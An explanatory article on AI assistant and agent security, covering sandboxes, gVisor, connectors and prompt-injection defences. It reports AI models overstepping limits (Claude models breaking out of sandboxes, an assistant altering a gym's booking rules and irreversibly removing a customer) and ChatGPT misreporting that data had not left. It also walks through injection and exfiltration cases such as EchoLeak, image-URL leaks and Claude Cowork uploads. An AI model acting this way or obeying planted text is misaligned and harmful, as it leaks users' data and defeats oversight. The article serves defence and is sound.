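# Security boundaries of AI assistants: from the sandboxed chat to agents with local files, API keys and account access

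## What a chat assistant and an agent can each reach

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model, a system that produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. Assistants come in two forms. A *chat assistant* answers in a conversation, and any code it executes runs on the provider's servers. For the second form, the *agent*, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model outputs a request for an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model outputs the next request. Many agents do this on the user's own computer, with access to the user's files and logged-in accounts. Both forms may use the same model, but a mistake or trick that does little harm in a chat can do great harm when an agent has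 this access.

A user might ask an assistant to sort a folder of forty receipts by month and add up the totals. One receipt, a PDF from a shop the user hardly remembers, contains white text on a white background. The user can't see this text, but the model receives it along with the price and the date. The text is an instruction to find any keys nearby and send them to a certain address. This example is invented, but Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes a September 2025 demonstration in which white text in a PDF got the agent in Notion, a document service, to send a client list to an outside server.

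### Which parts can enforce a limit

Five parts of an assistant matter here: the model, the harness, the tools, the stored state and the credentials.

The model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, such as a request to open a file, which another program has to execute. Training and standing instructions make some requests unlikely but cannot rule any out, because the model's output is probabilistic. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account by Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports that in a benchmark of planted instructions, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to earlier failures.

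The *harness* is the program around the model. It assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and applies permissions. Because it is ordinary software, it can enforce a rule regardless of what the model reads. For example, a check that rejects every path outside the receipts folder works the same way however persuasive the text in a receipt is. Pirch and colleagues compare the harness to a kernel, the core of an operating system that controls programs' access to the machine, and the model to an untrusted user. But a real kernel runs with privileges that ordinary programs lack, whereas in all four open-source agents they examined, the code that controlled file access had the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. A check also works only if every way of reaching a file goes through it. In a demonstration that Willison reports from November 2025, the file viewer in Antigravity,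 Google's coding tool, blocked access to a file of secrets, but the model read the file with a shell command instead.

*Tools* are the functions a model can call, such as reading a file, searching the web or sending a message. They limit the model to the operations they support. A function that can only read a database cannot delete a row, whatever input the model sends, but a shell runs any command, so it gives the model nearly all the access the user's account has.

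*Stored state* means chat history, saved memories and instruction files (text files such as AGENTS.md that an agent loads as guidance when it starts). None of it enforces rules, so an instruction such as "Never leave the receipts folder" is just more text for the model, and later text can override it.

*Credentials* are passwords, login sessions and API keys (strings that a program presents to an online service in place of a password). The service enforces limits on what each key can do, so a key that permits only reading cannot send mail. But the service checks only the key, so anyone who steals it gets the same access.

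A *security boundary* is a point where a mechanism the agent cannot overrule checks each access, as when an operating system refuses to open a file that belongs to another account. That check helps little on a personal laptop, because the agent runs under the account of the person who started it and can open whatever that person can. Security engineers call this *ambient authority*. An agent started to sort receipts, for example, can also read the user's cloud keys, though nobody meant to give it those. Ambient authority largely determines the *blast radius*, which is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. If an agent has access only to copies of forty receipts, the most it could do is destroy those copies or expose the information in them to a stranger.

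### Where the harm starts

Anthropic sorts the risks by origin: the user, the model, or someone outside.

User misuse includes carelessness. A user who tells the agent to delete duplicates and approves a command they don't understand may lose the only copies of half their receipts.

Model misbehaviour is a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models break out of a sandbox to finish a task. It does not expect better models to end this, because they make fewer mistakes but find more unforeseen ways around restrictions. The Australian press reported an everyday case in August 2026. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes how an assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change.

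Outside attackers work through files, tools and the network. Examples include the line of white text in the receipt and conventional attacks on the software around the model.

Planted instructions and user carelessness call for different defences at the level of the model. A filter that looks for planted instructions doesn't help when the user is careless. A security boundary works the same way whatever the cause, because if the keys never enter the agent's environment, nobody can get them out of it.

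In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee an ordinary-looking email with a prompt attached and a request to run it. The employee pasted the prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt asked the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Sending data to someone who should not have it is called *exfiltration*, and in this exercise an outsider achieved it through the user. Anthropic's defences in the model are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, but here the user had entered the request.

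### Why a model takes a receipt for an order

In *prompt injection*, a model reads text with instructions planted in it and follows them as if its user meant them. The instructions can arrive through the user, as in the pasted prompt, or through content, as in the receipt. Willison, who coined the term, reserves it for cases where trusted and untrusted text are mixed. He uses *jailbreaking* for talking a model into saying something embarrassing, and he complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss injection as somebody else's problem.

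*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the harness's instructions, the user's request and the text of the receipt enter the model as one sequence of tokens, and that models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older flaw in websites, where text typed into a form could run as a database command. Programmers fixed that flaw by marking the typed text as data, which the database then never executes. A language model predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no enforced separation between data and instructions, and David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed.

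David C prefers to treat the model as a *confused deputy*, a program that someone without its privileges manipulates into acting on their behalf. The shop that issued the receipt cannot open the user's key file, but the agent can, and the white line lets the shop use the agent's access. David C recommends a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading a receipt would then have only the access the user would grant the shop.

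Models have become much harder to fool. In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a test it had commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, which used 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three current Claude models in Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier rather than the user approves each step. Willison would like independent confirmation, and doubts that any such mode could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a normal part of the job.

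An earlier result supports his caution. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Most of these were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Zero in 720 is good evidence about those 72 scenarios, but an attacker who can keep rewriting the receipt can try others.

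### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison proposes a test for what a planted instruction could achieve if the model followed it. The test checks whether the agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An agent with all three is open to data theft. On a laptop, the receipt sorter meets all three conditions because it has the keys, reads the white line and can connect to the internet.

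The theft fails if any one of these is missing. Without private data, there is nothing worth sending, and without untrusted content, the attacker has no way to reach the model. If there is no exit, the keys may still enter the model's input, but they go no further. Willison generally finds the exit the easiest to remove. But finding every exit takes care, because loading an image from a web address or offering the user a link to click can send data out just as an upload can.

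An agent needs less access to destroy data than to leak it. Suppose a document contains an instruction in white text to empty a folder. The agent needs only permission to delete files, so blocking network access or moving the keys elsewhere doesn't prevent the deletion. Keeping out untrusted content does stop the attacker, but a careless user or a model error can still empty the folder.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) tries to fix this by widening the third item to "change state or communicate externally". An agent should have at most two of the three properties in a session, and if the task needs all three, it should not run unsupervised. Willison welcomed the change, since his own test covers only exfiltration, but soon objected that untrusted input combined with the ability to change things can do harm even when the agent has no access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher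 at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" in the second item includes any system that matters to the user. Meta also changed its label for the two-way combinations from "safe" to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, the rule works for the receipts, provided the user counts an ordinary folder as a sensitive system, which it is if it holds the only copies. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover agents' own mistakes.

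### Kinds of isolation

The usual boundary around an agent is a *sandbox*, an environment in which something outside the model enforces limits on files, network and processes. Sandboxes differ in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) divides them mainly by kernel. Process sandboxes and containers use the host's kernel, while a virtual machine has its own. gVisor, which Anthropic uses for its chat product, falls in between.

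| Kind | What it shares with the host | What an escape takes |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux) | The kernel and usually much of the file system, behind rules on what the process may open | A gap in the rules or a flaw in the kernel |
| Container | The kernel; it has its own view of files, processes and network | A flaw in the kernel or a careless setting |
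| gVisor | The kernel, but behind a second kernel in software that handles most requests itself | A flaw in gVisor and, as a rule, another in the host |
| Virtual machine | The hardware, by way of a hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines | A flaw in the hypervisor |

The order is rough. Prasakis regards containers as weaker than small virtual machines but declines to rank Seatbelt, which shares the host's kernel but also has that kernel enforce its rules. Implementation also matters a good deal. In Anthropic's experience, the standard components held up, and the failures were in the parts the company had built around them.

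The ranking also covers only one of the sandbox's two boundaries. Prasakis distinguishes the host boundary, which protects the computer, from the network boundary, which protects the data inside the sandbox. If an agent handles the receipts in a virtual machine with open internet access, the laptop is fairly safe, but the agent can send the receipts anywhere. The host boundary also doesn't protect a folder that the user has mounted (made available inside the sandbox). The agent may read, edit or destroy whatever is in it.

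### The receipts in a chat and on a laptop

Suppose first that the user uploads the forty receipts to a chat with no link to mail or other accounts. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, the assistant works on copies, and any code runs in a gVisor container on the company's servers, with a file system that lasts for one session. If the model follows the white line, it can't reach a key file or a mailbox. It may get the totals wrong or damage the copies, but the user can upload the originals again.

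A chat assistant can still cause some harm. If it gets a total wrong, the user may enter that total in a tax return. If it can reach the web, it may leak the receipts and anything it has stored from earlier conversations. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had extracted a user's name, home city and employer from an ordinary Claude chat through a vulnerability that Anthropic has since fixed.

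Now the user starts an agent in the home folder of a laptop, without a sandbox. The receipts are near a file of cloud keys, and the mail account is logged in. The agent opens the receipts in turn, and the seventeenth brings the white line into the model's input. If the model follows it, the next tool call reads the key file, which the operating system allows because the file belongs to the user. The call after that sends the contents to an outside address, and looks like any other web request on the network. The agent can also use the mail account to write to the user's colleagues in the user's name. A differently worded line could make the agent delete the folder, or copy the instruction into a memory file that loads at the next start. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast in general terms: an injection that produces misleading text in a chat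 can lead to unauthorised code, leaked data or irreversible actions in an agent with tools. The user can restore deleted files from a backup but cannot recall a sent message, and a thief can keep using a leaked key until the user revokes it.

Many people run agents without a sandbox. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 26 of 68 users of coding agents currently ran them in a sandbox and 35 never had. The sample was small and came largely from Prasakis's own circles, but a third of the respondents worked in security, so the general public is unlikely to use sandboxes more. In guidance issued with international partners, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends limiting agents to low-risk tasks and strictly controlling their privileges. Sorting receipts would count as low-risk almost anywhere, so the danger on this laptop comes entirely from the agent's privileges.

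Prompts that ask the user to approve a step, proxies that keep the keys outside the agent's environment, and rules that track where data may go all narrow the gap. The simplest measure is a sandbox that contains only the receipts folder. The agent then cannot reach the key file or the mail account, but the receipts are still exposed. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, had this weakness. It runs code in a virtual machine, but outside researchers showed that a malicious file in the user's work folder could get the agent to upload other files from that folder to an attacker's account. The upload went to Anthropic's own address, which the network rules had to permit for the product to work.

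## Hosted code execution in claude.ai and ChatGPT

Claude.ai and ChatGPT can both write a short program and run it on the provider's servers. For a task like adding up forty receipts, this is more reliable than predicting the total token by token. OpenAI introduced the feature in 2023 as Code Interpreter. Anthropic followed in September 2025 with a version that also creates spreadsheets, slides and documents. In both services the program runs in a container, whose limits apply to any code the model writes.

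### One request in claude.ai

Suppose the user uploads the receipts to claude.ai and asks for a spreadsheet of monthly totals. The model writes a Python script that opens the files, extracts the amounts and builds the spreadsheet. The harness runs the script in a gVisor container on servers that Anthropic isolates for this purpose, and returns the output to the model as text, including any error message. If the script fails on a badly scanned receipt, the model can write a new script. The user then downloads the spreadsheet, and the container's files disappear when the session ends.

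Files in the container last for one session, so a program altered by a planted instruction can't remain there and run in a later chat. The conversation stays in the user's history. According to *Create and edit files with Claude*, Anthropic also limits how long a task can run and how long a user can keep one container, and it never shares a container between users.

ChatGPT works in much the same way. OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT* says that the model runs Python on the files available to the session in a Jupyter notebook, a programming environment that keeps results from one step to the next. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, found that the container could also run shell commands and about ten other programming languages, even on a free account. He could find no documentation of these additions.

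### How gVisor separates the code from the server

A program opens a file or sends data by making a *system call*, a request to the operating system's kernel. In an ordinary container, those calls go to the host's own kernel, and a bug in how it handles them may let the program take over the server.

The usual precaution is a system-call filter, such as Linux's seccomp, which lists the calls a program may make and rejects the rest. This works well when the program's calls are known in advance. But a chat assistant may write almost any program, so the filter has to allow most calls, and each allowed call still reaches the host's kernel.

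gVisor's second kernel, the Sentry, runs on the host as an ordinary program and reimplements the parts of Linux that applications need. It intercepts every system call from the sandboxed code and handles it itself. If the receipt script requests its own process number, for example, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table and returns it, and the host's kernel receives no request at all. Some operations do need the host, such as making one process wait for another. The Sentry then makes a call of its own and never forwards the script's. If the Sentry's developers have not reimplemented a kernel feature, the script can't use it.

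gVisor also uses a system-call filter, but applies it to the Sentry. Since the Sentry is a single known program, its developers can write one strict list for it, and that list works whatever code the model produces. In the usual configuration, the filter prevents the Sentry from starting programs on the host or opening network connections there. The script can still do both inside the sandbox, where the Sentry provides its own versions. A separate process, the Gofer, supplies the files that the configuration allows.

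An attacker who exploits a flaw in the Sentry therefore controls a program that can request very little from the host. The host's kernel is unlikely to have the same flaw, because it shares no code with the Sentry. The Sentry is also written in Go, which prevents most of the memory errors common in kernels written in C.

gVisor's *Security Model* describes the limits of this design. The Sentry offers little defence against attacks that infer data from the behaviour of a shared processor, and it depends on the host to stop one container from using up the machine's resources. Sandboxed code can also make network connections unless the operator separately blocks them.

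### Whom the container protects

The provider can't assume that any customer's code is safe. gVisor recommends a separate sandbox for each customer, because anyone who takes over a sandbox gets access to everything in it. Anthropic similarly says that the container in claude.ai is meant to protect the company's own servers and to protect customers from each other.

Before launch, Anthropic focused most of its security work on network configuration, authentication between internal services, and the software that manages the containers. It had built these newer parts itself, whereas gVisor and seccomp had already withstood years of attack by capable adversaries. The standard parts have held, and the company's most consequential incident, in Claude Cowork, involved a failure in a network proxy it had built.

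This is Anthropic's account of its own systems. Anyone can inspect gVisor's code, but outsiders know the parts around it mainly from what the company publishes. Willison (2026) praised the account for its detail and complained that most sandbox products are too poorly documented for him to judge how far to trust them.

The user gets less protection from this arrangement. Nothing in the container can reach the laptop, but the receipts and the attacker's line of white text are in the same session, and isolation from other customers doesn't separate them. According to Anthropic, an attacker can trick Claude into leaking only what it can access in that conversation through the user's prompt, a project (a claude.ai workspace with its own files) or an active connection to another service. Someone who uploads forty receipts to an otherwise empty chat risks those receipts and whatever they type.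 If they upload them to a project full of contracts, with a mail connector switched on, they also risk the contracts and the mail.

### Which addresses the container can contact

On the Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans, Claude's container can connect to the internet by default, but only to a list of approved addresses. The list includes GitHub, two of Anthropic's addresses, and the public registries from which programmers download *packages*, ready-made pieces of software. For new Enterprise organisations, network access is off by default. For the Team plan, Anthropic's help page gives the default as "off" in one place and "package managers only" in another, so the owner of a Team account should check the setting.

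Team and Enterprise owners can choose among four network settings: no access, package registries only, registries plus domains they name, or the whole internet except a legal blocklist. Anthropic calls the last setting the riskiest and suggests that cautious organisations start with no access.

With the default list, the container blocks connections to an unknown address in the white line. But the list restricts only where data can go, so it may not stop an upload to a stranger's account on an approved site, which is how files leaked from Claude Cowork. Anthropic warns that planted text could still trick Claude into sending data to outsiders while network access is on. It runs a classifier that halts the work when it detects such text, and it advises users to watch what Claude does and stop it if necessary. This advice is hard to follow because people hand over forty receipts to avoid looking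 at each one.

Turning the network off is more reliable, because the block works whatever the model has read, but it limits Claude to the packages already in the container. Anthropic's claim that this setting removes the risk of a leak "entirely" holds for the container but not for the whole chat, because connectors can still communicate whatever the setting, according to the same page. Anthropic may also prevent Claude from running code in a chat once Claude has used a person's linked financial accounts there.

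ChatGPT's ordinary chat has a stricter rule. According to OpenAI, its Python environment can't make web requests or call outside services. In January 2026 Willison found that OpenAI provides two indirect routes. The container can install packages through a proxy on OpenAI's network, and a separate tool can download a file from the web into the container. When he had the model assemble an address containing extra data, the download tool rejected it because the address had not appeared earlier in the conversation. ChatGPT's browsing tool accepted a short assembled address, but a filter blocked a longer one containing earlier prompts. Willison thought the design was probably safe, but he wondered how it would hold up against a determined specialist.

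His tests did not cover every way data could leave the container. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported that the container could still look up website names, and that these lookups could carry conversation data out. In Check Point's demonstration, the user saw no warning, and ChatGPT said when asked that the data had not gone anywhere, so an assistant's assurance is poor evidence of what has left its container. OpenAI finished fixing the flaw on 20 February, and The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

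OpenAI now also offers code execution with a network connection. According to Chico State's help page *ChatGPT Work*, the Work mode, which is meant for longer tasks, runs code with internet access and keeps its files. A user who switches from Chat to Work in the same app therefore loses the protection of a closed network and temporary files. Developers who rent containers from OpenAI can allow connections to domains on their organisation's list, and OpenAI warns them to list only domains that an attacker couldn't use to receive stolen data.

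### Links, images and other exits

Even when the container has no network access, the user's browser can send data out when it displays the model's answer. If the white line gets the model to include an image whose address contains the shop names and totals, the browser sends those details as it loads the image, and the site's owner can read them in the server's logs. Willison (2023) called this a long-standing weakness of ChatGPT when OpenAI began checking images before displaying them.

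OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes the current check on links that ChatGPT opens. ChatGPT compares the exact address with an index of public web pages, which a crawler compiles without access to anyone's conversations. If the address was already public, it is unlikely to contain the user's private data, and ChatGPT can load it automatically. Otherwise, ChatGPT either has the agent try another site or warns the user before opening the address. OpenAI decided that a list of trusted sites would not be enough, because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere and frequent warnings teach people to click without reading. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that when the system detects conversation data about to go to a third party, it blocks the request or shows the user the data and asks for confirmation.

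Assistants that post in messaging apps can also leak data through link previews. Slack and Discord fetch each posted link to generate its preview, so the data can leave before anyone clicks, as Willison (2024) explained in a note on work by the security researcher Johann Rehberger.

| Exit | How data could leave | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | The browser requests the image's address | ChatGPT checks the address against its public index |
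| Link in an answer | The user clicks it | ChatGPT warns the user if it can't verify the address |
| Page or file that the assistant fetches | The provider's server requests the address | ChatGPT applies the index check to pages; its download tool requires an address already seen in the chat |
| Link preview | The messaging app fetches the link | The program that posts the message turns previews off |
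| Small app that the model builds in the chat | The app's code contacts another site | ChatGPT runs the app in a sandbox and asks for consent |
| Connector | The assistant writes to an outside account | The user or administrator disables the connector or its write actions |
| Public link to a conversation | Anyone with the link can read it | On individual plans, Claude blocks public sharing of chats that contain files made by its code |

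The index check limits data leaks but does not rule them out. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* argues that small amounts of data could still get out, and that the protection depends on OpenAI's developers remembering to apply it in each new feature. OpenAI claims only that the check prevents quiet leaks through the URL itself, not that the pages ChatGPT opens are trustworthy.

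OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting for users who want more protection. With it on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network, as OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains. ChatGPT also stops retrieving images from the web and downloading files into the container. Agent mode is disabled, and apps built in the chat have no network access. The setting barely affects the receipts task, which doesn't need the web.

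Lockdown Mode doesn't keep the white line out of the model's input, so the totals may still be wrong. Administrators of workplace accounts may also leave some connectors on. OpenAI doesn't guarantee that the setting stops every leak, and it names unforeseen combinations of features as one remaining risk.

### Planning for a sandbox to fail

Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in 2026 that agents under test had acted outside their intended environments. The reports show that even the companies that build these models can misjudge how well a sandbox will contain an agent, though neither report shows that anyone has escaped from the containers behind claude.ai or ChatGPT. A sandbox can leave open a route that its builders overlooked or misconfigured. In ChatGPT's container, for example, DNS lookups still provided a route out after OpenAI had blocked ordinary web traffic.

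gVisor itself warns that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture." For a provider, that means keeping valuable keys and other customers' data off the machines that run model-written code, so that an escape gains the attacker little. The user can apply the same reasoning before uploading anything. Monthly totals require the dates and amounts on forty receipts, but not the full bank statement that happens to be in the same folder.

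## Microsoft 365 Copilot and other assistants that read a user's accounts

Most receipts arrive by email, so a user who wants monthly totals may connect a mailbox to the assistant instead of uploading forty files. Any code still runs in the provider's container, not on the laptop. But the assistant can read years of correspondence, and anyone who knows the user's address can send text that the model may read. The container prevents neither problem because it only limits what code can do, and the mail service sends the mail directly to the model.

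### How a connector gets access

A *connector* links an assistant to an outside account, such as a mailbox or document store. Users can usually set one up without giving the assistant their password. For a mailbox, the mail service shows its own login page with a list of the permissions that the assistant's provider has requested. If the user agrees, the service issues the provider an *access token*, a string that grants access under set conditions (unrelated to the tokens of text that a model processes). Engineers call this token *delegated* because it lets the provider act on the user's behalf.

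The provider typically keeps the access token on its own servers. When the model requests a mailbox search, the harness adds the token to the request, sends it to the mail service and returns the results to the model. The token never needs to enter the model's context, so planted text can't make the model reveal it. But the model can still request anything the token permits.

The *scope* of a token is the set of actions and resources it permits, and the user's own permissions set a second limit. OpenAI says that connecting an app to ChatGPT does not override permissions in the source system, so an employee who can't open the payroll folder can't open it through the assistant either. Both limits are broad, and a scope for reading mail usually covers the whole mailbox, even if a task needs only forty messages. The user can revoke the token, but this doesn't erase data the provider has already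 copied.

Some connectors query the account live each time the user asks something. With others, called synced connectors, the provider copies the data in advance and searches its own copy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) explains that synced connectors carry less risk because a query triggers no live network request.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, has this kind of access built in. It uses Microsoft Graph, the interface to an organisation's Microsoft 365 data, to search sources that include the user's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chat history.

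### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot that they named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' own account.

The attack started with an email from outside the organisation that had instructions planted in it. The recipient didn't have to click on anything. Before Copilot answers a question, it searches the user's data for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's input. The email had no effect until the recipient asked a question that led the search to return it. The planted instructions then entered the model's input alongside internal documents.

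Microsoft had a classifier to catch planted instructions before they reached the model, but it missed this email, whose text could pass for instructions to the employee. Ravia adds that good collections of real-world injections are scarce, which makes such classifiers hard to train.

The attack could expose anything in the model's input, including the chat history, whatever Copilot had retrieved through Microsoft Graph, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The planted text made Copilot include an image in its answer with the data in the image's address, and the browser sent the data out when it loaded the image.

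Two defences should have stopped data from leaving this way. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter didn't recognise every way of writing a link. The browser was also limited to loading images from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft service that fetched other addresses on request, so the data could pass through Microsoft to the attacker's server. The leak from Claude Cowork followed a similar route.

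Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence of malicious use. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but customers of a hosted assistant depend on the provider to make such repairs. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

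Ravia calls EchoLeak the first attack of its kind on a major AI application that required no specific action from the user. Willison (2025) considered it less novel, describing it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, which also combined private data, hostile text and a way to send the data out. Both views can be true, because the method was familiar but earlier attacks often required the victim to click a link or open a malicious document in the chat.

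Ravia also proposes a narrower name for the flaw, *LLM scope violation*, for cases where untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Ravia argues that a precise name can lead to a precise defence, as when programmers developed a specific safeguard against stack overflows after distinguishing them from other memory errors. Aim sells a safeguard based on its findings, so it has a commercial interest in the new category. But the definition does identify something software can track, namely whether text came from inside or outside the organisation.

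*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends *provenance-based access control*, where the origin of a text determines which data it may be combined with. It also recommends separating trusted and untrusted text within the model's input, filtering input and output more thoroughly, and tightening the rules on what the browser may load. Provenance-based access control would address the cause most directly, but it conflicts with ordinary work. For example, an employee who asks whether a supplier's emailed offer matches the internal contract needs the assistant to read both.

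### Why auditing a connector is not enough

A company can audit a connector's code, its operator and the permissions it requests, but not the text that will later arrive through it. A mail connector with flawless code still delivers hostile emails. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes malware checks but loads a README, a project's introductory text, with instructions planted in it. Auditing the data is hardly practical for a mailbox, because the next email may change the result.

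Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to offer tools to a model. An *MCP server* is the program that provides the tools, and it can run on the user's computer or on someone else's. A user can inspect the code of a local server and *pin* its version, which means keeping one release until they choose to update. A remote server can change at any time after the user has approved it. For example, a user might approve a remote tool that extracts totals from receipts. A month later, the operator or an intruder could make the tool keep a copy of every receipt or add instructions to its results, and the user's approval would still be in force.

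Anthropic continually reviews the connectors in its directory. It recommends treating all others as untrusted and testing them first with fake data, in an environment where a malicious connector could do little harm. Testing catches a connector that is already malicious, but not one that changes afterward.

Local tools have drawbacks too. A pinned version gets no security fixes until the user updates it. Pinning also freezes only the tool's code, so a pinned mail tool still reads new messages. Without a sandbox, a local tool has the same access to the computer as the user.

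### How well models resist planted instructions

Once outside text reaches the model, the next defence is the model's own resistance to attack. The rate of about 0.1% given earlier for single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 comes from a benchmark that Anthropic has since retired. Claude models had scored near the maximum for several releases, so the test no longer distinguished between them.

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a report on the model's tests and safeguards) uses a replacement benchmark, built with the security firm Gray Swan, government institutes in Britain and the United States, and other model developers. People searched for attacks in 28 scenarios, and the benchmark uses 1,130 that worked well across several models. Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives results on this benchmark for its newer models, in summaries updated to October (Anthropic, 2026).

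| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.0% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without the extra safeguards in its products, and tested its competitors' models through public services that may include similar safeguards. Anthropic still has an interest in the result.

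Luna did much worse than Sol in the table above but slightly better in OpenAI's own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that instructions hidden in content succeeded, on average, 2.94% of the time against Luna and 3.77% against Sol. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* notes that for the earlier GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported only on known attacks against connectors. Comparing percentages from different developers' reports is therefore risky.

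Attack success also depends on how the hostile text reaches the model. For Haiku 5.5, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 0.2% in coding, 4.0% in tool use and 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen. Reading mail through a connector is closest to tool use, so the model may be safer reading an inbox that way than on screen.

Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. In another test of Opus 5, an automated attacker trained against earlier models made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Real attackers usually know less about their target, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) considers it impossible to prevent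 prompt injection in general but sees much progress in blocking specific cases.

### From one hostile message to a thousand

A low success rate per message can still add up. If each hostile message succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the outcomes are independent, all *n* messages fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

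If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. An attacker could make 1,000 attempts by sending one message to each of 1,000 employees.

Attempts are independent if the failure of one message doesn't change the next one's chance of success, which is unlikely in practice. A classifier that catches a message will probably catch a copy of it, and some tasks may be much easier to attack than others. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula predicts 38% within ten and 99% within 100. In the coding test of Opus 5, it predicts at least one success in about 27 of the 40 scenarios, about twice the actual number.

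An attacker who learns from each failure can instead raise the chance of at least one success, because *p* then rises from one attempt to the next. So the 63% figure illustrates how small risks accumulate and isn't a forecast for any particular company. If each of 1,000 messages has a 0.1% chance of success, the expected number of successes is one, whether or not the attempts are independent. Dependence affects only whether successes are spread out or clustered, with long quiet periods between clusters.

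### What the controls cost

Some attacks will get past the model, so the remaining protection comes from limiting what the assistant can do next, though each limit also makes the assistant less useful.

| Control | What it prevents | What remains possible | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only scope | Sending, editing and deleting through the connector | Leaks through links, images or other tools | The user sends replies and files messages by hand |
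| Confirmation before sending | Messages that the user recognises as wrong | Careless approvals, and exits that need no approval | Work stops until the user responds |
| Restricted link fetching | Leaks through unapproved addresses | Leaks through approved services that pass data on | Some images and pages don't load |
| Inspection of tool results | Planted text that the classifier recognises | Text that looks like normal content | Each call takes longer, and false alarms interrupt work |
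| Restricted mode | Leaks through the features it disables | Wrong answers, and leaks through features left on | The assistant loses live browsing and some connected services |

A read-only scope is a good default for the receipts, since adding up totals doesn't require sending mail. But EchoLeak needed only Copilot's ability to read and the browser's ability to load an image. OpenAI advises administrators against write actions whose results a broad or unknown audience might see, because a comment on a public page can carry data out just as an email can. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to send data out, but it can supply data for an attacker to send by another route.

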